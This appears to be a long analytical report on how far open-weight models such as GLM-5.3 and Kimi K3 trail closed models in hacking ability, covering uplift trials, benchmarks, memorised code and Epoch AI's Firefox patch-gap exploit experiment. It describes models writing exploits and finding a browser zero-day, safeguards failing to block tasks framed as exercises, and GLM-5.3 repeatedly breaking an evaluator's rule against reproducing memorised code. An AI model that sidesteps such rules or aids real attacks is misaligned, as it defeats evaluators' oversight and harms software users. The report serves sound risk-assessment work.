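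Studies disagree about whether novices or experts gain more. RAND's trial and the reverse engineering study both suggest that novices do. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that people with little experience of network data became significantly better at detecting intrusions with a model's help. But in a hacking contest on the training platform Hack The Box, agents substantially helped experienced teams, while less-skilled teams did worse with them (IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026)). The analysis covered 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams registered for one category or the other instead of being assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The findings may differ because a chatbot supplies knowledge that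 novices lack, while an agent on a hard task needs someone who can tell when it is going wrong. As agents need less direction, novices may gain more from them too.

Only the oldest of the four trials clearly used an open-weight model, and Meta was testing its own product. Its participants all worked without AI first, so practice may have inflated the gains. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash partly because its safeguards didn't often interrupt authorised security work. DeepSeek has published the weights of another model, V4-Pro, but participants used V4.1-Flash through an API, so the trial didn't measure what private use adds. None of the four trials reports testing a model with its refusals removed.

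The trials also compared AI with no AI, so they measured uplift over a pre-AI baseline and can't show the marginal risk of a new release. Measuring that risk would require at least three groups: one with the closed services and older open-weight models attackers can already use, one with the new model as released, and one with the new model after its refusals are removed. Open weights would make such a trial easier to run because every participant could use exactly the same model for the whole study. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that a closed model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that researchers could no longer use the earlier version.

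## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability

Trials with people take months, so most evidence about a new open-weight model comes from testing the model alone and comparing its scores with those of closed models. Evaluators often express the result as a *capability lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is four months, anyone can use an open-weight model on their own hardware in August to do what only the best closed models could do in April.

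Defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The length of their head start depends on how soon attackers can download an equally capable model.

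### Reading a lag from dates and scores

For a given score s,

lag(s) = date an open-weight model first reaches s − date a closed model first reached s.

This measure is hard to apply because developers release models at irregular intervals and two models seldom get the same score. Suppose one closed model scores 45% in February, another scores 60% in April, and an open-weight model scores 50% in August. The April model was the first closed one to reach 50%, so the lag is strictly four months. An evaluator who looks for the closest score would pick the February model and report six months. Another might draw a straight line between the two closed models' scores, find where it crosses 50%, and report a little over five months.

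In this example, the lag at 60% is at least four months and will keep growing until an open-weight model reaches that level. A lag can be measured only at levels that open-weight models have already reached, so published lags are a poor guide to how long these models will take to match the latest advance.

Evaluators also have to choose between the date a model is released and the date its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. An attacker who wants to run a model privately has to wait for the weights, so counting from the earlier date slightly understates the lag for that attacker.

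### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with closed models on 70 short tasks and on its cyber ranges. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, attacks on websites, and cryptography. AISI sorts them by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them.

| Level | Typical experience needed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
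| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. This held at all four levels, though the comparison at the expert level is coarse because it had only eight tasks. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

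The open-weight models were further behind on the 32-step range, The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled after step 11. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, so its lag on the range was at least seven months.

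AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag probably narrowed, but the two estimates overlap, the newer one comes from only two models, and V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network is at or above the top of the newer estimate. AISI treats results on simulated networks as weaker evidence than those on short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on.

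### What CAISI's scale measures

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which also implies a four-month lag. CAISI's report gives scores on two benchmarks: ExploitBench and the hardest part of CTF-Archive, a collection of capture-the-flag problems from a training site run by Arizona State University.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
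|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The CTF-Archive score is the percentage of problems solved. ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing on V8, Chrome's engine for web-page code, gives partial credit. It checks for 16 signs of progress on each of 41 known flaws. The early signs include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last is *arbitrary code execution*, or making the program run any instructions the attacker likes. Mythos Preview's score of 57.2 is the percentage of signs it achieved across all the flaws, not the percentage of flaws for which it wrote complete exploits.

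To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model gets one number for ability, θ, and each task gets one for difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI stretches this scale in its charts so that a 400-point lead corresponds to ten times the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 60% chance of success has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. For a model 200 points behind it, those odds are divided by 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, which gives odds of 0.474 and a 32% chance of success.

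The same 200 points look quite different on easy and hard tasks.

| Success rate of the stronger model | Success rate of a model 200 points behind |
|---|---|
| 99% | 97% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 10% | 3% |

A small gap between two models on easy tasks can become a large one over a long attack. Suppose an attack consists of 32 easy steps, with no second tries. A stronger model that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete the attack about 72% of the time, while a weaker model that succeeds at about 97% would complete it about 37% of the time. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 looked further behind on AISI's simulated network than on the short tasks.

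CAISI chose this method because it is simple and predicts results well, but it assumes that a single ability determines success on every task. If that were strictly true, the stronger of two models would score higher on every benchmark, apart from chance. But in CAISI's own results, Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and somewhat behind it on CTF-Archive. Treating each average as the success rate on one typical task puts GLM-5.2 roughly 280 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but only 190 behind on CTF-Archive, and a single figure for the gap averages over differences of this size.

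### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 later in July, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The gap was largest at the final stage, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the leading models achieved on an average of 20.

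On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, and the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. Two closed models had completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can finish the attack but is weak evidence of how often it would.

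*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar improvement. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multistage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never a whole scenario. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025, and closed models began to complete some in early 2026, so open-weight models reached this milestone about half a year after closed ones. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended searches for flaws in real targets, Kimi K3 made progress but completed none.

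### GLM-5.3

The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 was much larger. In August, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at 78.0%. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. By these figures, GLM-5.3 had no lag in triggering known flaws, but it trailed Mythos 5 on ExploitBench by an unknown length of time.

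Outside testers got results similar to those of developers, who have an interest in good scores. One tester was Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is part of a government technology agency and separate from the British AISI. Its findings come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which also gives CAISI's September score for GLM-5.3. The table shows scores out of 16 as percentages.

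| Model | Z.ai | CAISI | AISI and CAISI jointly | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21.4% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 32.2% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | about 61% | – | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 38.1% | – | 32.6% |
| Mythos Preview | – | 57.2% | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | 78.0% | – | – | – |

Every evaluator that tested both GLM models found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight of the 41 flaws, seven of them with arbitrary code execution. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none.

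GLM-5.3's 61% is higher than the score CAISI gave Mythos Preview in July, but this doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is better. The September figure counts the best of three tries at each flaw, which raises scores considerably. If tries were independent, a model that succeeds on a fifth of single tries would succeed at least once in three tries about half the time. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

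Anthropic's comparison also implies a lag of about four months, the time between the release of Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). The difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's, and repeated attempts at the same flaws would make the estimate less certain.

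A company would normally like its own model to look far ahead, but near parity supports Anthropic's argument that Z.ai's release was dangerous. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the model Anthropic chose for comparison, but Anthropic had already replaced that model with Mythos 5 when it published the result.

Irregular's results show a larger gap between open-weight models and the newest closed ones. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the tests weren't identical. Both samples are small, but the difference between 23% and 90% is too large to be explained by chance. Easier scenarios could explain part of the difference, if GPT-6 Astra was given them.

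These estimates date from July to October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model is stronger than GLM-5.3 overall, but Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. General benchmarks therefore can't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro shortened the lag in cyber capability. An evaluator would have to run it on the same hacking tasks as GLM-5.3, preferably after trying to restore the ability Moonshot reduced.

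### Why the estimates differ

The published lags for 2026 range from about four months to at least seven.

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model or level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, ranges | V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
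| CAISI, combined scale | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Leading American systems | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier on the same index | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It seems to contradict CAISI's estimate for the same model, which may be partly because of the date from which the lag is counted. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February 2026, when the closed frontier was about where CAISI and AISI had already placed GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 would then be almost no improvement over its predecessor, which is hard to reconcile with the ExploitBench results. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, gives March or April, close to the release of Mythos Preview. Unlike a lag measured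 at release, which stays fixed, a lag measured up to the present grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model appears.

The choice of tasks also has a large effect on the estimated lag. AISI's two estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months. Open-weight models seem to do relatively well on short, well-defined problems and worse on long ones. Irregular came to a similar view after testing Kimi K3, and attributed the remaining gap less to basic security knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long operations. The lag in hacking may also differ from the lag in other skills. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index.

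*Elicitation*, the work of bringing out what a model can do, can matter even more. When Japan's institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, below the 2.80 of its supposedly weaker predecessor. GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading tool for 32 of the 41 flaws, and the harness had preserved its reasoning in only 6.4% of the exchanges. The institute then changed three settings at once, so that the harness returned the model's earlier reasoning to it and explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. With these changes, GLM-5.3 submitted work for every flaw and scored 8.34, nearly fourteen times its first score.

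If the institute had accepted the first run, it would have reported that GLM-5.3 was less capable than GLM-5.2. Its study of GLM-5.2, published four weeks earlier, had concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The error in the new run was easy to notice because the result was absurd. An error that cut the score by only a third would have looked like an ordinary result and made open-weight models appear months further behind. The institute also warns that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks it.

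The comparison with Opus 4.8 is also weak because the institute retested both GLM models with the corrected settings but reused its Opus 4.8 score of 32.6% from the earlier study. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% in CAISI's harness. GLM-5.3 would still lead against that score, by about 14 percentage points instead of 20.

CAISI turned off the filters around the American models when it measured capability, so its scores describe what developers and trusted defenders can get from these models. An ordinary customer would often run into the filters on exploit tasks and might get less from a stronger closed model than from GLM-5.3.

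The measured gap also depends on the *reference model*. GLM-5.3 scored higher on ExploitBench than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the best closed models that anyone could use in July. Among restricted models, it scored close to Mythos Preview and well below Mythos 5. An estimate of how long defenders have to prepare should include the restricted models, because defenders with access to them can start work before the public can.

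Most of the evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by about four months on short tasks and exploit writing, and by somewhat more on multi-step attacks. Comparing one evaluator's estimate for GLM-5.2 with another's for GLM-5.3 would not show a reliable trend, because differences in method are as large as the changes such a trend would measure.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

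Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones is measured in months, but the risk also depends on how much better the closed models are. If closed models improve at a steady rate, a constant lag means a constant gap in ability, but a sudden improvement can widen that gap a great deal while the lag stays the same.

Suppose the top score among closed models rises 20 points a month on a scale like CAISI's, and open-weight models follow exactly five months behind. Then in April, a new closed model adds an extra 200 points.

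| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,040 | 940 | 100 |
| April | 1,260 | 960 | 300 |
| August | 1,340 | 1,040 | 300 |
| September | 1,360 | 1,260 | 100 |

The lag is five months in every row. On a task that the best closed model solves 60% of the time, the open-weight model would succeed 46% of the time in March and 21% in April. In September, the open-weight model would match the closed models' earlier leap in a single month. Defenders who had watched only open-weight models would have had little warning of that gain.

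AISI describes the April 2026 releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on its expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The July study found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from before this jump, and AISI cautioned that the result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

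In mid-July, Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models by roughly three to five months, no worse than GLM-5.2's lag, but the gap in capability was large. It scored above GLM-5.2, which CAISI had placed level with February's Opus 4.6, and far below April's Mythos Preview, so closed models must have passed its level between those two releases. It wrote no complete exploit for any of 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

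GLM-5.3 made up much of that gap within weeks. Z.ai reports that its ExploitBench score rose by 30 percentage points in the two months after GLM-5.2, though the closed frontier had by then moved on to Mythos 5. For defenders, the sudden improvement in the models attackers could download matters at least as much as the average lag.

### What remembered code does to the scores

Benchmarks usually use published software and known flaws, which models may have seen in training. To examine how much such exposure helps, Irregular gave GLM-5.3 open-source programs with deliberately inserted vulnerabilities, then reviewed the records of successful runs with help from an AI agent. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successes examined.

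A model that has memorized the original version of a file can identify a planted flaw by detecting the changed line, without analyzing why the change is dangerous. This wouldn't work on a real zero-day, because the flaw was already in the code the model was trained on, so there was no clean version to memorize. High scores on planted flaws are therefore weak evidence that a model can find unknown ones.

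The remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding it had already made in others, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that the model would have failed four times out of five without its memory. An evaluator could measure the effect properly by planting the same kinds of flaws in newly written programs that no model had seen and comparing the success rates.

Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, because the memorized material is in the model's weights. Telling the model not to use that material doesn't work reliably either. In separate tests, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as legitimate successes.

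Irregular saw closed models use memory in the same way. If open and closed models benefit equally, their absolute scores are too high but the lag between them may be about right. However, later models may benefit more. ExploitBench uses flaws that became public after 2023, and Japan's institute warns that models may have seen analyses, fixes or exploits for them in training. A model released in August could have learned from material that appeared too late for one released in April. That would raise later models' scores on a fixed set of flaws and make the lag look shorter, though nobody has shown how large the effect is.

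A model's memory of known vulnerabilities is also less of a problem when the test is used to assess attacks on old software. Many attackers use known vulnerabilities against people who haven't installed the fix, and a model that remembers how such a vulnerability works is useful to them. The ExploitBench results are better evidence of that threat than of the ability to discover new flaws. Irregular's hardest tests, which use real targets, come closer to measuring discovery, and neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 completed any of them.

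### What a test without defenders leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders who respond to alerts, its designers deliberately included an attack path, and the attacker starts with access to the network. A real intruder has to gain that access first and can't be sure that any route to the goal exists. TechInformed concludes that Kimi K3's completed run can't show how reliably the model could attack corporate networks.

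ExploitBench also simplifies the problem, by running V8 without the rest of the browser. A real browser confines web-page code in a *sandbox*, a barrier that keeps a compromised part of a program away from the rest of the computer. Japan's institute stresses that arbitrary code execution in its test doesn't by itself let an attacker escape the sandbox or control the machine. That would usually take another exploit.

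These omissions affect both open and closed models, but probably not equally, because failed attempts reduce an agent's chances of success much more on a defended network. If closed models need fewer attempts over a long attack, as Irregular's comparison suggests, tests without defenders understate their advantage, and the lag against well-protected organisations could be longer than the measured one.

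Many organisations aren't well protected, however. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the single completed run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it initial access. The test range had no defenders, which is fairly realistic for a small firm where nobody watches the alerts. For such a firm, the more doubtful assumptions are that the attacker already has a way in and that a complete path to the goal exists.

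## Tests of open-weight models on real software

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could attack software that people are using now, a question that cyber ranges and benchmarks leave open. The target was Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. The experiment took place in the patch gap, when a security fix is public but users don't have it yet.

### The two halves of the patch gap

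Firefox's source code is public, so its developer, Mozilla, normally publishes a fix before shipping the next version. Attackers can start studying the fix at once, and each user remains exposed until they install the new version. Updating promptly shortens only the exposure after the release, since before then there is no update to install.

Mozilla tries to reveal as little as possible about security fixes. It describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the experiment. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that Mozilla restricts access to the bug reports until most users have updated. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, notes that attackers have been able to exploit the gap between a fix's release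 and its installation for decades, but only with great skill and speed.

Closed models had already made it easier to turn patches into exploits. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, whose source code isn't public. The slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The flaws became public after the models' training data ended, so Mythos Preview couldn't have learned about them from that data.

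Eight out of 18 is a success rate of 44% per patch, but an attacker needs only one patch that works. If five similar fixes are waiting for release and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (10/18)⁵ ≈ 0.95.

Most fixes are probably harder to exploit than the ones Anthropic tested, but a single release can contain many. Firefox 159 has 167 security patches, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

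### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested whether a model that anyone can download, unlike Mythos Preview, could also turn fixes into attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the public information available on the day that version came out, and told it to look for fixes that the version didn't yet contain. The model then had to recognise which code changes concerned security, choose which flaws to use and combine them into an attack, all without help.

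An attack succeeded if the model built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. An attacker with this access could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people signed in to websites. This test is harder than ExploitBench, which leaves out the browser's sandbox.

GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12. Compromising each version cost about $1,000 at API prices. Over those 40 days, each version was current for a little under a week on average, so an attacker who started on release day and took the full 48 hours would have had more than four days to use the exploit before the next version appeared.

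The researchers ran GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, and neither refusals nor provider safeguards hindered them. They presented the task as a security exercise, though Ament and colleagues say their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's. An attacker wouldn't have needed to remove the model's refusals or rent a server for this job. Self-hosting would mainly have protected the attacker from a provider later checking its records.

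### The unpublished flaw

The six successes are not independent. In the most recent versions, the flaws that GLM-5.3 found through published fixes gave it only limited control of the browser, and Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It got past those protections with another flaw, which nobody had published. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla about it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

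GLM-5.3 therefore went beyond reading patches and found a zero-day in a browser that Mozilla had been searching for flaws with leading closed models since February. This is much better evidence of discovery than Irregular's tests with planted flaws. But the repeated successes partly reflect how long one weakness went unfixed. If Mozilla had fixed it in August, some of the attacks might have failed.

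Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder, but whether such attacks would still work on version 159.0 is unknown. Running the same set-up on several later versions would show how much the result depended on that one flaw.

### What the $1,000 leaves out

Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on API fees for the Firefox work, of which six attacks at $1,000 each account for only about $6,000. The total also includes building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. Whether an unskilled attacker could repeat the result for $1,000 depends on how much of this preparation they could skip.

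Some of it was probably necessary only for research, because the researchers had to withhold information that appeared after each release, whereas someone attacking today's Firefox can let the model use the live internet. But if the researchers learned from the preliminary tests which instructions and tools worked, a novice would lack that knowledge and might spend the $1,000 on a set-up that fails. The API fees also don't account for the researchers' time and expertise.

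A group that attacks repeatedly can spread the cost of preparation. If it spent $94,000 once and then $1,000 on each release, the average would be about $16,700 per release over six releases and under $3,000 over fifty, or about a year of weekly releases. If someone shared a finished set-up, other people might need to spend only the $1,000 per release, at least until a change to Firefox broke it. The experiment is good evidence that a competent group with a modest budget could carry out this attack, but weaker evidence about a novice who starts with nothing.

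### The failure against Chrome

Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent around $100,000 on compute. Epoch AI spent a similar amount on Firefox, so a smaller budget can't explain the difference in results. Chrome may be harder to attack, or GLM-5.3 may have happened to find a second flaw that completed its attacks in Firefox but not in Chrome.

Ament and colleagues don't think the failure is strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better instructions or a more capable model. They suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be a stronger attacker, based on early benchmark data. But they wrote this before Moonshot published the model's weights, and Moonshot says it cut hacking data from the model before releasing them.

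A test by Anthropic shows how much easier it is to build an exploit once someone has identified the flaws. Antipov (2026), in *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия*, reports that a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a reliable exploit in eight hours, with about 20 minutes of human attention and an estimated $20.40 in API fees. Such an exploit mainly threatens people who haven't updated their software, while Epoch AI was trying to attack people who had.

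Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open-weight models will change the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment couldn't settle that because it measured only what an attacker can do with published fixes, not how many flaws Mozilla could find and repair with the same model.

### Anthropic's browser test

In another Anthropic test, a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for weaknesses in a local Linux build of a popular browser, without any fixes to point it towards a flaw. Within a day, Antipov reports, it had found several previously unknown flaws in the part of the browser that runs web-page code. It combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Anthropic didn't name the browser but informed its developer.

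This is close to what Epoch AI's researchers saw, and each result is more credible because two separate teams found similar things. But Anthropic's result is a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish how often such a search succeeds. A local build may also differ from the version people install, for example by having different protections active.

In the same series of tests, Anthropic's specialists used GLM-5.3 to find possible flaws in networking software and in drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware such as wireless adapters. They were still checking these findings when Anthropic published its results.

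### Z.ai's 2,436 findings

Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to discover 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The projects included operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old.

Outsiders could check very few of these findings. In *GLM-5.3*, noze reports that on 18 August, four days after the announcement, Z.ai's public register listed 53 findings (about 2%) as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo. An embargo keeps the details private while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. This is normal practice and no reason to suspect that the findings are false. Neither status shows whether the maintainers have confirmed or fixed a finding.

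The register doesn't isolate the model's contribution either. Clouditera, a Chinese security company, submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%). Another company and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted 742 more. These teams could supply the expertise to choose targets and discard false alarms, so the total reflects what specialists achieved with GLM-5.3.

Other large searches show how much a total depends on the stage at which it is counted. The CyberGym figures come from the researchers who built the benchmark. Anthropic publishes a running count for searches with its own models, and the security company Trail of Bits publishes one for an AI-assisted search of open-source software.

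| Search | First count | What later stages showed |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 759 crashes | 9 distinct zero-days |
| Anthropic | 37,966 candidate findings | Outside firms reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 reported potential bugs | 466 fixes accepted and 213 more proposed |
| Z.ai | 2,436 findings | 53 disclosed |

The CyberGym search produced about 84 crashes for every confirmed zero-day. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they examined, but they had examined only a sixth of the candidates. Z.ai's figure of 2,436 is probably closer to the reviewed findings than to raw crashes, because security teams submitted the findings it counts. Still, nobody outside the programme can yet treat it as a count of real vulnerabilities. The number of completed fixes may be much smaller for some time, because volunteers maintain many open-source projects and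 have to examine each report.

### From a working exploit to a harmful attack

Epoch AI's exploit worked on the researchers' own copies of Firefox, but a criminal would have to get victims to open the malicious page. One convincing message might be enough to reach a particular journalist who uses Firefox. Reaching thousands of people would take a hacked website, a large phishing campaign or paid advertising, and most visitors would use another browser.

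The exploit also has to work the first time. GLM-5.3 could study a crash and try again, but a crash on a victim's computer may end the attack and leave evidence. Anthropic notes that an attacker may get only one attempt, so stability is often critical in exploits that people buy and sell.

Each use also risks discovery, and once Mozilla learns of the flaw, it can fix it for everyone. If each visit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading a defender to the exploit, the chance that a defender has found it reaches 50% after about 7,000 visits. An attacker can therefore use an exploit widely for a short time or sparingly for longer, and a spy with five targets faces a much smaller risk than a gang that needs thousands.

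Criminals then have to turn stolen passwords into money. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes an underground economy of payment channels, markets for hacking tools, and brokers who sell access to networks. Saxe argues that no single task holds most of this economy back, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks. This seems right, and it implies that cheaper exploits alone would have a limited effect on criminals whose main difficulty is finding buyers or moving money. As Axios points out, most attacks already use known flaws that companies haven't patched, so many attackers don't need an exploit for an up-to-date browser.

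*GLM-5.3*, by the hosting company Donweb, reports that Lambert noted nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. The obstacles above may partly explain why. Epoch AI published its experiment more than three weeks after that date.

### What faster fixes change

An attacker can use a patch-gap exploit only for the time that remains after building it:

usable time = patch gap − time to build the exploit.

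The table applies this to the fastest time in Epoch AI's experiment and to its 48-hour limit.

| Patch gap | Usable time if the exploit takes 48 hours | Usable time if it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 days | 13.5 days |
| 7 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 3.5 days | 1.5 days | 3 days |
| 1 day | None | 12 hours |

Shortening the gap from 7 days to 3.5 removes 70% of the slower attacker's time but only 54% of the faster one's. Shortening the gap therefore helps less as models get faster, though it is still worthwhile. Mozilla has halved Firefox's release cycle and now ships updates weekly, according to Antipov. It can't keep shortening the cycle, because a new version needs several days of testing and a faulty update could break the browser for millions of people.

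Mozilla can also make its fixes less informative. It once again withholds regression tests until the patched version is out. These tests check whether an old flaw has returned, so they can reveal to an attacker how the flaw works. Mozilla also plans to stagger its fixes, though it has given no date. Escaping the sandbox usually takes a second flaw, so an attacker who never sees fixes for both kinds at once has to find one of the two independently. GLM-5.3 did find an additional flaw by itself in Epoch AI's experiment, so staggering might not have stopped those attacks. Staggering should work better as Mozilla removes the flaws that models can find unaided.

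Mozilla has also shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February, with the help of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as in the same period of 2025. Counts of published advisories exaggerate the increase because, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer, Mozilla now lists separately some flaws it used to group together. Each fix protects people who install it, but it also gives attackers a clue they can use against people who haven't. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models found. The capability lag therefore protects users less than it seems to, because once a fix shows where to look, a weaker model may be able to exploit a flaw it couldn't have found itself.

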